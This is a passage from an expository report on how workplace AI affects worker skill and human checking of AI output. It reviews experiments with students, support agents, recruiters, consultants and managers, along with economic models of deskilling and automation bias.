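where initial ability and solo share are both relative to the average participant. People who started out weaker gained more, and so did people who thought for longer before asking. When the researchers put the number of requests in place of solo share, its coefficient was practically zero (0.0004).

The link with independent thinking is weak (95% interval for the coefficient, 0.002 to 0.246) and may not be causal, since keener participants might both think longer and improve more. Still, a firm worried about never-skilling would need to know whether its trainees try the problem before consulting the AI, and would learn little from counting how often they consult it.

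*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that varied the design of the AI used by nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot that would supply answers, some with a tutor version that gave guidance instead, and some without AI. The trial took up four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Practice scores rose by 48% with the unrestricted chatbot and by 127% with the tutor. In an exam without AI, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as students who had never had AI, so their higher practice scores brought no detectable gain in what they could do alone.

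### Support agents when the AI went down

Field evidence from customer support suggests the opposite. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them from the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Between late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an assistant that read each chat and suggested replies. Its developers had trained it on past conversations and marked which ones came from top performers. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions.

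With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled became no more productive and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with the AI did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six. However, these results measure performance with the AI's help, and a newcomer who pastes in good replies may look experienced without having learned anything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the phrase "learning curve" for that reason.

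Outages of the AI assistant, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, offered a way to test whether agents had learned from its suggestions or only copied them. On 10 September 2020, an engineer crashed the system during a load test, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from its usual 30–40% to almost 100%. If agents had only been copying, they should have slowed to their old pace or worse during outages.

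After three months with an AI that suggested replies, customer service agents handled chats faster than they used to, even during outages when no suggestions appeared. After only about a month, they were hardly faster during outages than before they had the AI. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved this way. Those who had mostly ignored them were no quicker during outages, however long they had had access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying unfamiliar replies, such as a recap of the problem or a more sympathetic phrase, and seeing how customers reacted. Before the AI, agents were trained in short weekly sessions in which a manager reviewed a few chats and often just told them to work faster.

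This is some of the best evidence that AI can teach people a job, but it has several weaknesses. The only outcome available for individual chats was their length, and an agent can end a chat quickly without solving the problem. The estimates are also imprecise, and the gain during outages (15–25% shorter chats) looks larger than the gain when the AI was working (10–15%). Agents probably aren't better off without the tool, so outages may have happened when customers had easier questions. Agents who chose to follow the suggestions may also have been quicker learners in general. Finally, the study compared each agent's performance with the period before the AI arrived. Newcomers who had the AI from their first day have no such period, so the outages provide little evidence about the people most at risk of never-skilling.

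### AI that coaches the trainer

At a large European financial firm, AI improved the training of telephone agents but did not help them answer calls. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, followed 147 agents through almost 188,000 calls in 2023. Each agent met a personal trainer about every two weeks. Trainers used to pick three recent calls to discuss, but both they and the agents complained that these were often unrepresentative. The firm then introduced software that analysed all of an agent's calls, recording the topic, how long the customer spent on hold, and habits such as using filler words. Only the trainers could see the results, and they decided what to tell the agents.

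The average call became about 60 seconds (9%) shorter. Agents with less than four months in the job improved by 17% and longer-serving ones by 7%. The new agents put customers on hold for less time, which suggests they had less need to look things up or ask a colleague. They improved most on the topics they had struggled with before. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, although only about 7% of calls received a rating.

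Because the agents never used the AI, all of these figures measure unassisted performance. But the firm introduced the system to two teams in May and two in July, with a fifth as the comparison, so anything else that happened to those teams at the same time could have affected the result. Many agents in the fifth team were also veterans who did not take part in the regular training. Fouarge and colleagues obtained similar results when they left the veterans out, and when they compared the May teams only with the July teams, which worked at a distant site. Their study shows that AI can help newcomers learn if it takes over part of the trainer's work, but it doesn't show what happens when AI does part of the newcomer's own work.

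### Why the results differ

In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) compares the school trial with the support-agent study and suggests that their results differ because of what people do with the AI's output. A support agent revises a suggested reply, sees how the customer responds, and moves on to a similar case, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. Tsipursky offers this as a hypothesis because neither study tested it, but other experiments bear on parts of it.

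People may learn more from AI output when it serves as an example for later tasks than when it only answers the current one. The solution to 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2, which doesn't help with the next fraction problem, but a good reply to an angry customer is also a model for later replies. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with cover letters for job applications. People who practised with an AI writing tool later wrote better letters on their own than people who had practised without it, even though they had spent less time and typed less during practice. In a second experiment, people who only saw an AI-written letter, and could not edit it, improved as much as those who used the tool, so the benefit apparently came from seeing good work.

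But an example only helps people who study it. The programmers who had the AI write all their code received a correct worked example of Trio, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. By contrast, the support agents had to read each suggestion closely enough to decide whether to send it, and on average they used only 38% of them. Two recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) describe a similar contrast. One had AI write the questions for screening calls and felt like someone "just reading from a prompter". The other had it write complicated formulas and explain why they failed, and believed this was a way of learning.

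How people used AI also mattered in a proctored experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. AI can therefore improve unassisted performance even after a single session, provided that it doesn't replace the work people learn from.

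Time may explain some of the disagreement. The support agents showed almost no lasting gain after one month but a clear one after three, which an hour-long experiment would have missed. Short experiments could also miss harm that takes months to build up, and longer exposure evidently does not always turn a loss into a gain. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release and found that students spent less time on problems and retained less.

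The studies also tested different skills. Chat length reflects fluency, tone and knowing where to find a document. Shen and Tamkin tested whether people could explain why something had gone wrong. A support agent could become faster at ordinary chats without getting better at diagnosing a fault that is new to the AI. AI help can also leave people's own skills unchanged. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues, who gave non-technical consultants AI for data science and compared it to an "exoskeleton" because the added ability disappeared when the AI was taken away. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign of harm, and some gains carried over to questions people answered alone right after an AI-assisted task. But those questions did not require people to apply the same skills to a new task, and the paper does not claim that the result was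 learning.

Perhaps the most important difference for a firm is whether newcomers still do the whole job. The support agents handled every chat from start to finish, and even on a normal day the assistant made no suggestions in about a third of them, so the agents kept practising alone. In other arrangements, AI handles one stage of the work and passes on the rest. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales agents in which a chatbot spoke to customers first and filtered out the uninterested ones. The skilled agents benefited most, while the less skilled took longer over their calls because only the difficult customers reached them. The experiment measured sales work with the AI in place, so it doesn't show what the less skilled agents went on to learn. But beginners would normally start with the easy calls that these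 agents lost.

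## Why employers may let skills erode

A firm that relies on AI can treat its workers' skill like a backup generator, which costs money to maintain every year and is useful only when the main system fails. AccComp's managers let their accountants' skill erode without realising it, but a firm that knew exactly what it was losing might do the same.

Suppose an AI orders stock for a chain of shops better than the chain's ten planners could. To keep the planners in practice, the firm has them forecast some products by hand each week, which costs €60,000 a year in time and poorer orders. Each year there is a 10% chance that the AI breaks down for several weeks. A breakdown would cost the firm €1 million in missed sales and wasted stock if the planners were out of practice, but only €300,000 if they were practised. Practice therefore saves €700,000 in a year with a breakdown, or €70,000 a year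 on average, which is slightly more than it costs.

| Chance of a failure in a year | Loss that practised planners would prevent | Average saving per year | Saving minus the €60,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €0.7 million | €70,000 | +€10,000 |
| 2% | €0.7 million | €14,000 | −€46,000 |
| 2% | €4 million | €80,000 | +€20,000 |
| 0.5% | €4 million | €20,000 | −€40,000 |

If the AI becomes more reliable and nothing else changes, the firm should stop paying for practice. But failures may do more damage as they become rarer, because a firm that trusts its AI will let it order for more shops and keep fewer other safeguards. At a 2% chance of failure, practice is worth its cost if it would let planners prevent more than €3 million of the loss. Ten people forecasting by hand can cover only a limited number of products, so they may save little more when a failure hits a thousand shops than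 when it hits a hundred.

Rare failures also give managers little to learn from. If the chance of a failure is 2% per year, a manager who stays for three years has a 94% chance of never seeing one. In that case, her accounts will show €180,000 spent on practice and no benefit from it.

### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

In the example, the firm trains either all its planners or none. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) uses a two-period mathematical model to work out which workers a profit-maximizing firm would have practice their skills, and how much. A worker's skill, s, is the share of a standard workload that she would complete correctly without the AI. The AI completes a larger share, A, when it works, but it fails with probability p, and then she must do the job alone. The firm chooses her engagement, h, which runs from 0, where the AI does everything,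 to 1, where as much of the work as possible goes through her.

While the AI is working, engagement lowers output, because she is worse at the job than the AI. The firm accepts this only for the sake of her skill in the next period, which changes by the difference between two amounts:

gain from practice = φ × h × p × (1 − p) × (A − s)

loss from disuse = γ × (1 − h) × (1 − p) × (A − s)

Here φ is the speed at which people learn and γ is the speed at which they forget. The skill gained and the skill lost both grow with the gap between the worker and the AI. The gain contains p × (1 − p) because Singh and colleagues assume that people learn both from working alongside a good AI and from coping alone when it fails, so they learn most from a mix of the two.

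Her skill holds steady when the gain equals the loss, which happens at an engagement of h = γ / (φp + γ). With values from one of the paper's illustrations (φ = 0.5, γ = 0.3), she needs an engagement of 0.57 if the AI fails 45% of the time, 0.86 if it fails 10% of the time and 0.97 if it fails 2% of the time. The firm therefore has to do more to preserve her skill when it needs that skill less often, which is a version of Bainbridge's irony.

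The analysis starts with workers who cannot leave. The second period is the last, so the firm has no reason to maintain skills and lets the AI do everything. In the first period, it steers each worker towards a target level of skill and no higher. Market pay rises increasingly steeply with skill, so above the target the firm would be paying more for an ability it uses only when the AI is down. In the same illustration, the AI scores 0.5 when it works, and the target is about 0.25. A planner who starts at 0.20 gets full engagement and rises to 0.24. One who starts at 0.25 gets an engagement of about 0.6 and stays there. One who starts at 0.40 gets none and falls to 0.38.

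The firm therefore gives the most practice to its weakest workers and lets the better workers' skills decline. If it expects the AI to be more reliable in the second period, it lowers the target, and in this illustration it stops all practice once it expects the AI to fail less than about 10% of the time. But in the model, the only loss from a failure is the work that the planner cannot complete in that period. The model has no equivalent of the €4 million failure, so it covers AI failures that become rarer but not ones that also become larger. It also assumes that the firm knows how skilled each worker is, and AccComp's managers did not know this.

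### What changes when workers can leave

When a planner leaves, her employer loses her skill. If a third of the practised planners leave before the AI fails, and unpractised ones replace them, the €70,000 average saving in the first row of the table falls to about €47,000 and no longer covers the cost. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued more generally that competing employers will not pay for training that is equally useful elsewhere, so workers have to pay for it by accepting lower wages while they learn.

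Singh and colleagues add a reason for firms to do the opposite. They introduce a second, identical firm and assume that both pay the same market wage, so a firm can attract workers only by offering a job that builds more valuable skill. Even a firm that faces no future failures may then offer practice to recruit workers. It offers the most practice to workers just below the AI's level. Letting them practice sacrifices little output, and because pay climbs steeply at the top, a little extra skill is worth more to them. Competition for workers can therefore shift practice from the least skilled to the most skilled.

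Which effect is stronger depends on how much workers care about the skill a job would give them. If they choose jobs mainly for other reasons, such as the commute, both firms provide less practice than a firm whose workers could not leave, as Becker's argument implies. The two firms may also choose different levels of practice. In one example, one firm gives its workers full engagement, while the other gives none and shares in the benefit when workers move. The firm that trained nobody earns 7.73 per worker, and the one that trained earns 7.47. The example assumes an AI that fails 72% of the time in the first period, so it shows that free-riding is possible but is weak evidence of how common it would be with the AI that firms buy.

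### Costs that fall on other people

A firm can make the right choice for itself and still preserve too little skill for everyone else. In the earlier example, the chain of shops has a 2% chance of failure. If practised planners would prevent €2.5 million of its losses in a failure, their practice saves the firm €50,000 a year on average, less than the €60,000 it costs. If they would also spare suppliers and customers €1 million, the total saving averages €70,000 a year, and the practice is worth paying for. But the firm receives only €50,000 of that saving, so it has no reason to pay.

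Workers lose too, because they will need their skills for longer than their manager will. Caosun and Aral (2026) model this difference in *The Augmentation Trap*. They assume that AI use displaces practice, so that an analyst who spends half her time using AI eventually falls to half her potential skill. In one illustration, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets AI use at 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker ends up at 75% of her potential under the manager's choice, compared with 86% under her own. If their time horizons differ enough, she may be worse off than if the AI had never arrived, which is the trap in the paper's title. Even if she could choose her own level of AI use, she might rationally give up some skill if the early gains in output were large enough.

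Customers might pay extra for a firm whose staff can still do the work, but they have trouble telling which firms those are. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that more liability cover for AI does not reveal which firms have preserved their staff's skills unless insurers inspect how staff work with AI.

Some of the harm falls on the next generation of workers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners learn by working beside an expert. They can offer only their labour in return, because they have no savings and cannot borrow against skills they do not yet have. When machines take over entry-level tasks, that labour is worth less, and the best experts take on fewer beginners. Every beginner still finds a job, but some now work for weaker experts, learn less and later become weaker teachers.

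In Ide's main example, automation cuts the number of beginners per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, but its growth from one generation to the next falls from about 30% to about 10%. After three generations, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the automation. The values are illustrative, and the result can reverse if AI frees experts to supervise more beginners. This mechanism differs from never-skilling through lack of practice, since the beginners in the model do as much work as before.

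Direct evidence that AI is moving beginners to weaker mentors is so far mostly anecdotal, but there is better evidence that the mentor matters. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues' study of a Fortune 500 firm, where younger engineers who sat near experienced coworkers received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other firms were also more likely to hire them away, so part of the benefit went to employers that had not trained them.

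Knowledge can also be lost when people of the same generation stop sharing it. A programmer who solves a problem and posts the answer online helps others as well as herself, but if an AI gives her the answer, she has nothing to post. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows that shared knowledge could in theory disappear this way if the AI is accurate enough and people sharply reduce their own effort in response. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal of their model, cites as partial evidence a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but a decline of that size is far from collapse.

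### Why a worker may check less than her employer wants

Employers decide how much practice a job contains, but workers decide how carefully to check what the AI produces. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and accept the result, or give it to the AI and check. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. She weighs her own reward for a correct result against her effort. Her employer gains more from a correct result, loses more from a wrong one and bears only part of the burden of her effort. It therefore wants her to check more than she chooses to, even if she is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI.

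The paper's default values make the conflict concrete. A planner is right 75% of the time by hand and the AI is right 65% of the time. She gains 8 from a correct result and loses 6 from an error, while her employer gains 14 and loses 12 and bears 30% of the cost of her effort. If working by hand costs her 2 in effort, her own payoffs are

by hand: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 2.5

AI, unchecked: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

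and her employer's are

by hand: 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.9

AI, unchecked: 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9

The employer requires at least 6.4. She met that standard before the AI was introduced, but she falls below it if she accepts the AI's output unchecked. Whether she checks depends on how good she is at finding errors. With maximum effort, a poor checker in the table would catch 17% of the AI's errors, and a good checker would catch 67%.

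| Planner | Effort cost by hand | What she does once she has AI | Value to employer before AI | Value to employer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, poor checker | 2 | Accepts its output unchecked | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Average speed, good checker | 2 | Checks its output | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Slow, good checker | 4 | Checks its output | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Fast, poor checker | 1 | Keeps working by hand | 7.2 | 7.2 |

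The slow planner who checks well rises above the standard, while the planner of average speed who checks badly falls below it. Even the planner of average speed who checks well puts in only 72% of her maximum effort and catches 59% of the errors, although her employer would prefer maximum effort.

A more accurate AI can leave the employer worse off. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, the fast planner gets 3.8 from accepting its output and 3.5 from working by hand, so she switches to accepting it. Her value to the employer drops from 7.2 to 6.2, below the standard, because the AI is still less accurate than she is. Once the AI is at least as accurate as she is, accepting its output unchecked no longer hurts the employer in this model. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks where the AI is accurate enough that people accept its output unchecked but still less accurate than they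 are, such as orders that depend on a planner's private information.

Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 completely right alone and 15 with AI, but took about a third less time with AI. The AI alone got 14. A difference of two X-rays is too small to prove anything, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration. The model also treats checking ability as fixed, although that ability may fade without practice, as it seems to have done at AccComp.

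### What executives report

Many senior managers believe that their firms are already losing skills. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm BCG of 70 senior executives in several industries. Half said they were observing deskilling, more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years, and 53% were worried about junior staff developing more slowly. *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in November on a survey by General Assembly, a training company, of 510 heads of human resources and training at large firms in six countries. Of these, 52% said that AI use was degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration.

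These figures come from opinion surveys, and both firms sell help with the problem they describe. The respondents also disagreed about which skills are at risk. The executives BCG surveyed thought judgment and problem framing were the most exposed and empathy and active listening were relatively safe, whereas General Assembly's respondents saw damage to much the same social skills. Neither firm tested any workers. The studies that tested people without AI had mixed results and did not measure business judgment or conflict resolution, so they can neither confirm nor refute the executives' views.

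Only one in ten of the companies in BCG's survey had a company-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against deskilling, and a third had never explicitly discussed it. Companies that took no action may have calculated that practice costs more than it saves, or they may never have made the calculation. The General Assembly survey makes the second explanation more plausible for many of them. In that survey, 36% of respondents used course completions as one of their main measures of success, and 26% said that a major challenge was telling whether someone who had finished an AI course was competent.

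## Why people check less when AI is usually right

The planner in Huang and colleagues' model knows how accurate the AI is and accepts its output unchecked because that suits her better. Other people stop checking when they would benefit from continuing, which is a sign of automation bias. This bias leads to two kinds of error, commission and omission, which Skitka and colleagues distinguished in 1999 in research on automated decision aids.

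Suppose a clerk pays 2,000 invoices a month, and an AI flags about 20 of them as possible duplicates. If it flags a genuine invoice and he rejects it without looking, he makes a commission error. If it misses a duplicate and he pays it, he makes an omission error. He can prevent the commission errors by looking up 20 invoices, which takes perhaps an hour. To prevent the omission errors he would have to go through the other 1,980 as well, and then the firm might as well not have bought the AI. (People are also bad at noticing rare failures even when they do keep watch.)

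### When it makes sense not to check

A clerk who ignores the 1,980 unflagged invoices isn't necessarily biased. Checking takes time, and it is worth the time only if

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that a check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong order costs a shop €200, a planner who checks finds 60% of the wrong orders, and each check takes €4 of her time. If the AI gets 5% of orders wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × €200 = €6 on average, so she should check. If it gets 3% wrong, a check saves only €3.60, so she should let the order through.

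| Orders the AI gets wrong | Average saving from a check | Better choice | Wrong orders that reach the shop | Cost of errors and checks, per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €6.00 | Check | 2% | €8 |
| 3% | €3.60 | Accept | 3% | €6 |
| 1% | €1.20 | Accept | 1% | €2 |

When the AI improves from 95% to 97% accuracy, more wrong orders reach the shop, because the planner, who used to catch most of the errors, stops checking. The shop is still better off, since it saves more on checking than it loses on the extra errors. So if errors rise after a firm installs a better AI, its staff may be relying on the AI for good reason. To show automation bias, a researcher needs a rough estimate of what the missing checks would have cost and how much they would have saved.

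The planner can also reason correctly but use the wrong error rate. If orders for promotions make up a tenth of the total, an AI that gets 21% of them wrong and 1% of routine orders wrong has an overall error rate of 3%. Checking a promotion order then saves about €25 on average, six times what the check costs. If she knows only the overall rate, she will skip that check along with the rest.

Economists call an AI "jagged" if its reliability varies in this way between tasks that look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) combines jaggedness with the conflict of interest that Huang and colleagues describe. A worker who saves herself effort by using the AI will use it even on some tasks where her firm expects a loss from its use. This happens more often when the AI is more jagged, because an AI with a good average score is less reliable in her own work than the score suggests.

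### A model in which better AI leads to worse decisions

In the planner's case, a more accurate AI let more errors through. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, derives the same result for hiring. A recruiter decides whether to interview each candidate, who is either suitable or not. An AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* sets how informative the scores are. At *a* = 1 they are pure noise. As *a* grows, suitable candidates score closer to 1 and unsuitable ones closer to 0. If a share *p* of all candidates is suitable, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is suitable is

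P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can follow the AI's score, or he can investigate the candidate and learn the truth, which takes effort *C*. A correct decision is worth 1 to him. If the score leaves a 4% chance of error and *C* is 0.1, he follows the score. In general, he investigates only when *P*, the probability that the candidate is suitable given the score, lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A better AI leaves him in this much doubt less often, so he investigates fewer candidates.

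With half the candidates suitable and C = 0.1, the model gives these results:

| *a* | AI alone is right | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Recruiter with AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 99.3% |

As the AI improves, joint accuracy first falls and then recovers. The dip is small with these values, and the recruiter is better off with each improvement because the effort he saves matters more to him than the extra mistakes. His employer, who cares about the mistakes and not about his effort, would do better with the AI that is right 75% of the time than with the one that is right 87.5%.

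In the model, a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. Dell'Acqua assumes this to keep the mathematics simple, and expects a similar dip if effort only improves accuracy. But the assumption rules out any AI that is better than a recruiter who is trying hard. It also means that algorithm aversion can never do harm in the model, because a recruiter who underrates the AI investigates more candidates and always gets the right answer by doing so.

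### Recruiters and 44 job applications

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelancing platform at their usual rates, which averaged $40.25 an hour. Each had an hour to decide which of 44 applicants for a software job to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an OECD survey of adult skills that had also tested respondents' mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right. More accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

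He randomly assigned each recruiter to work without AI or with an AI that was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. Recruiters first judged 4 applications alone and 8 with the AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. They then judged the 32 applications that counted. The results leave out 19 people who failed an attention check.

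| AI | Time per application | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | – | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 30 seconds | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 19 seconds | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% accurate | 19 seconds | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 |

The paper's main claim is that recruiters did better with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. The difference in plain accuracy was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The evidence is stronger but still borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06) on the weighted score, which gives 10 for a right decision made with extreme confidence and 1 for a wrong one.

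The difference in time is large and very unlikely to be chance, but it does not quite fit the image of falling asleep in the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent one and a half times as long. The 75% group did not click on significantly more of each application, so they may have spent the extra seconds weighing their own view against the AI's.

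The 75% AI mostly helped recruiters who said they had considerable experience, raising their accuracy by 3.1 points and that of the others by 0.4. With the almost perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained less than the others, 10.9 points compared with 16.8. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced people are more willing to depart from the AI's advice, which helps only if the advice is poor.

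### Collins's objection

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, Collins (2024) compares the recruiters' results with what the AI would have achieved alone. The 75% AI would have got 75% right, almost exactly what recruiters achieved with it, so their overrides did about as much harm as good. The 85% AI would have got 85% right, but recruiters using it got only 74%. On this reading, the recruiters overrode the AI too often, and a firm with this task should let the AI do it alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' average result is consistent with this, since pairs tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the person.

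Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, and he notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as percentage. One AI was said to have been performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other "well" and making "some". He suspects that people react to such words more than to the figures. Another sign that the description put people off the 75% AI is how rarely recruiters agreed with it. Two people who judge independently and are right 72% and 75% of the time will agree on about 61% of applications. Recruiters agreed with the 75% AI on only 53%, as though its recommendation counted against a candidate.

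Two findings still stand. People who believed their AI was less accurate spent more time on each decision, a result that Collins himself thinks is more likely to hold up. Raising the AI's accuracy by ten points also brought no detectable improvement in the decisions recruiters made with it, so a firm that pays for a better algorithm may not get better decisions if people still make the final choice.

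The advice to choose a worse AI does not hold, at least for work like this. It depends on the model's assumption that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong on more than a quarter of the applications. They had little to add because the applications came from the same survey data that engineers had used to build the algorithms. Recruiters might add more in a real firm, where they often have private information, such as what a team's last hire lacked.

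In this experiment, which has become a standard illustration of automation bias, algorithm aversion reduced recruiters' accuracy more than automation bias did. Recruiters with the high-quality AI overruled it on about a quarter of the applications. They did about two points better than recruiters without AI, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, incorrectly says that they "blindly followed" the AI and made worse decisions than recruiters without it. The recruiters with the almost perfect AI made the clearest mistakes. They overruled it on 15% of the applications, and nearly every one of those decisions was wrong, even though they had read that the AI was right more than 99% of the time, had tried it out on eight applications, and stood to earn more by being right.

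### Consultants and a task beyond GPT-4

Automation bias does serious damage only when people give up a judgment that was better than the AI's. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that set up such a case with 758 consultants at BCG. Each consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then a leading language model), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

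Senior BCG staff designed the tasks to resemble the consultants' ordinary work, and the firm uses versions of some of them to screen job applicants. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The researchers chose another task, a complex management problem, because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. On that task, 84% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60 to 70% of those with it, an average drop of about 19 percentage points.

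These consultants, unlike the recruiters, were good at the task. Most of those who answered wrongly with GPT-4 would probably have answered correctly without it, so checking its answer against their own analysis should have been worth the effort. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the fall to overreliance. They note that language models produce plausible wrong answers, and that people can't easily tell in advance which tasks a model will fail, even in a field they know well. A consultant who knew only that GPT-4 was good at much of her ordinary work had some reason to trust it on this problem too, like the planner who knows the AI's overall accuracy but not its accuracy on promotions.

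The researchers measured the fall on a single task that they had picked for the AI to fail, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks in practice. Models have also improved a lot since 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the boundary of AI's abilities as expanding, and a current model may well solve the problem that GPT-4 could not. AI will still have limits, but experience is a poor guide to them because they move. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes how people who have learned to use AI only where it has proved safe stop seeing what it does elsewhere, so they can go on avoiding it for tasks it has since become able to do.

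### An AI with a job title

Whether people check also depends on the cost of an error, and they may count only the part for which they feel responsible. For example, if an AI gets 5% of orders wrong, a check might save €6 on average and cost €4. If the planner feels responsible for only half of the loss, the check is worth only €3 to her, so she skips it even though the AI is no more accurate.

Some firms may be weakening this sense of responsibility by presenting AI agents as colleagues, with names, job descriptions and places on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its charts. About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to review five job descriptions or budget documents that contained deliberate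 errors, with a limit of 20 minutes, and 813 gave usable responses. Managers in the same field all saw the same documents but read different accounts of who had drafted them. One group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool, another that the author was an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, and a third that the author was a human employee called Alex.

Across the whole sample, labelling the AI an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool" made no significant difference to how well managers reviewed the documents. But managers whose employers already had AI agents on their organisation charts detected about 16% fewer errors under the "AI employee" label, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which describes the version of the paper published in July 2026. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for an MIT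 research group, gives the same figure for this subgroup.

In the preliminary draft from March, the 16% refers to a measure called F1, which combines the share of errors that a manager finds with the share of her objections that are justified. If a document contains ten errors and she flags six passages, four of them rightly, she has found 40% of the errors and 67% of her objections are justified, which gives an F1 of 0.5. In the subgroup, F1 averaged 0.44 under the "AI tool" label and about 0.07 less under the "AI employee" label. The share of errors found fell from 37% to about 30%, so managers missed most of the errors under either label.

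Wiles attributes the effect to a shift in responsibility. She told HCAMag that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think Steve did. One manager told the researchers that when something went wrong with an agent named Kevin, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake. Managers feel responsible for what their human staff produce, as Wiles explains in The New York Times' *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), so they check it closely. With an AI employee, a manager seems to stop regarding the work as her own without feeling answerable for the AI as she would for a subordinate.

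The managers' answers fit this account. When they divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leadership and the AI, those in the subgroup assigned about 9 percentage points less to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI under the "AI employee" label. They were also more likely to request a second reviewer, which would be unexpected if they simply trusted the AI more. The managers' share of responsibility and their checking fell together, but because Wiles and colleagues varied only the label, the experiment can't establish that one caused the other.

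The result is tentative because it comes from a small subgroup. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in organisations with AI agents on their charts, there were only about 190 of them, or some 60 for each label. Wiles and colleagues also report many other outcomes in their draft, such as willingness to adopt AI and worries about job security, and the label did not affect most of them. The more outcomes researchers test in a subgroup, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance. Firms with AI agents on their charts are also larger, and their managers use AI more. The researchers found that neither firm size, industry nor AI use explained the pattern, but some unmeasured difference still might.

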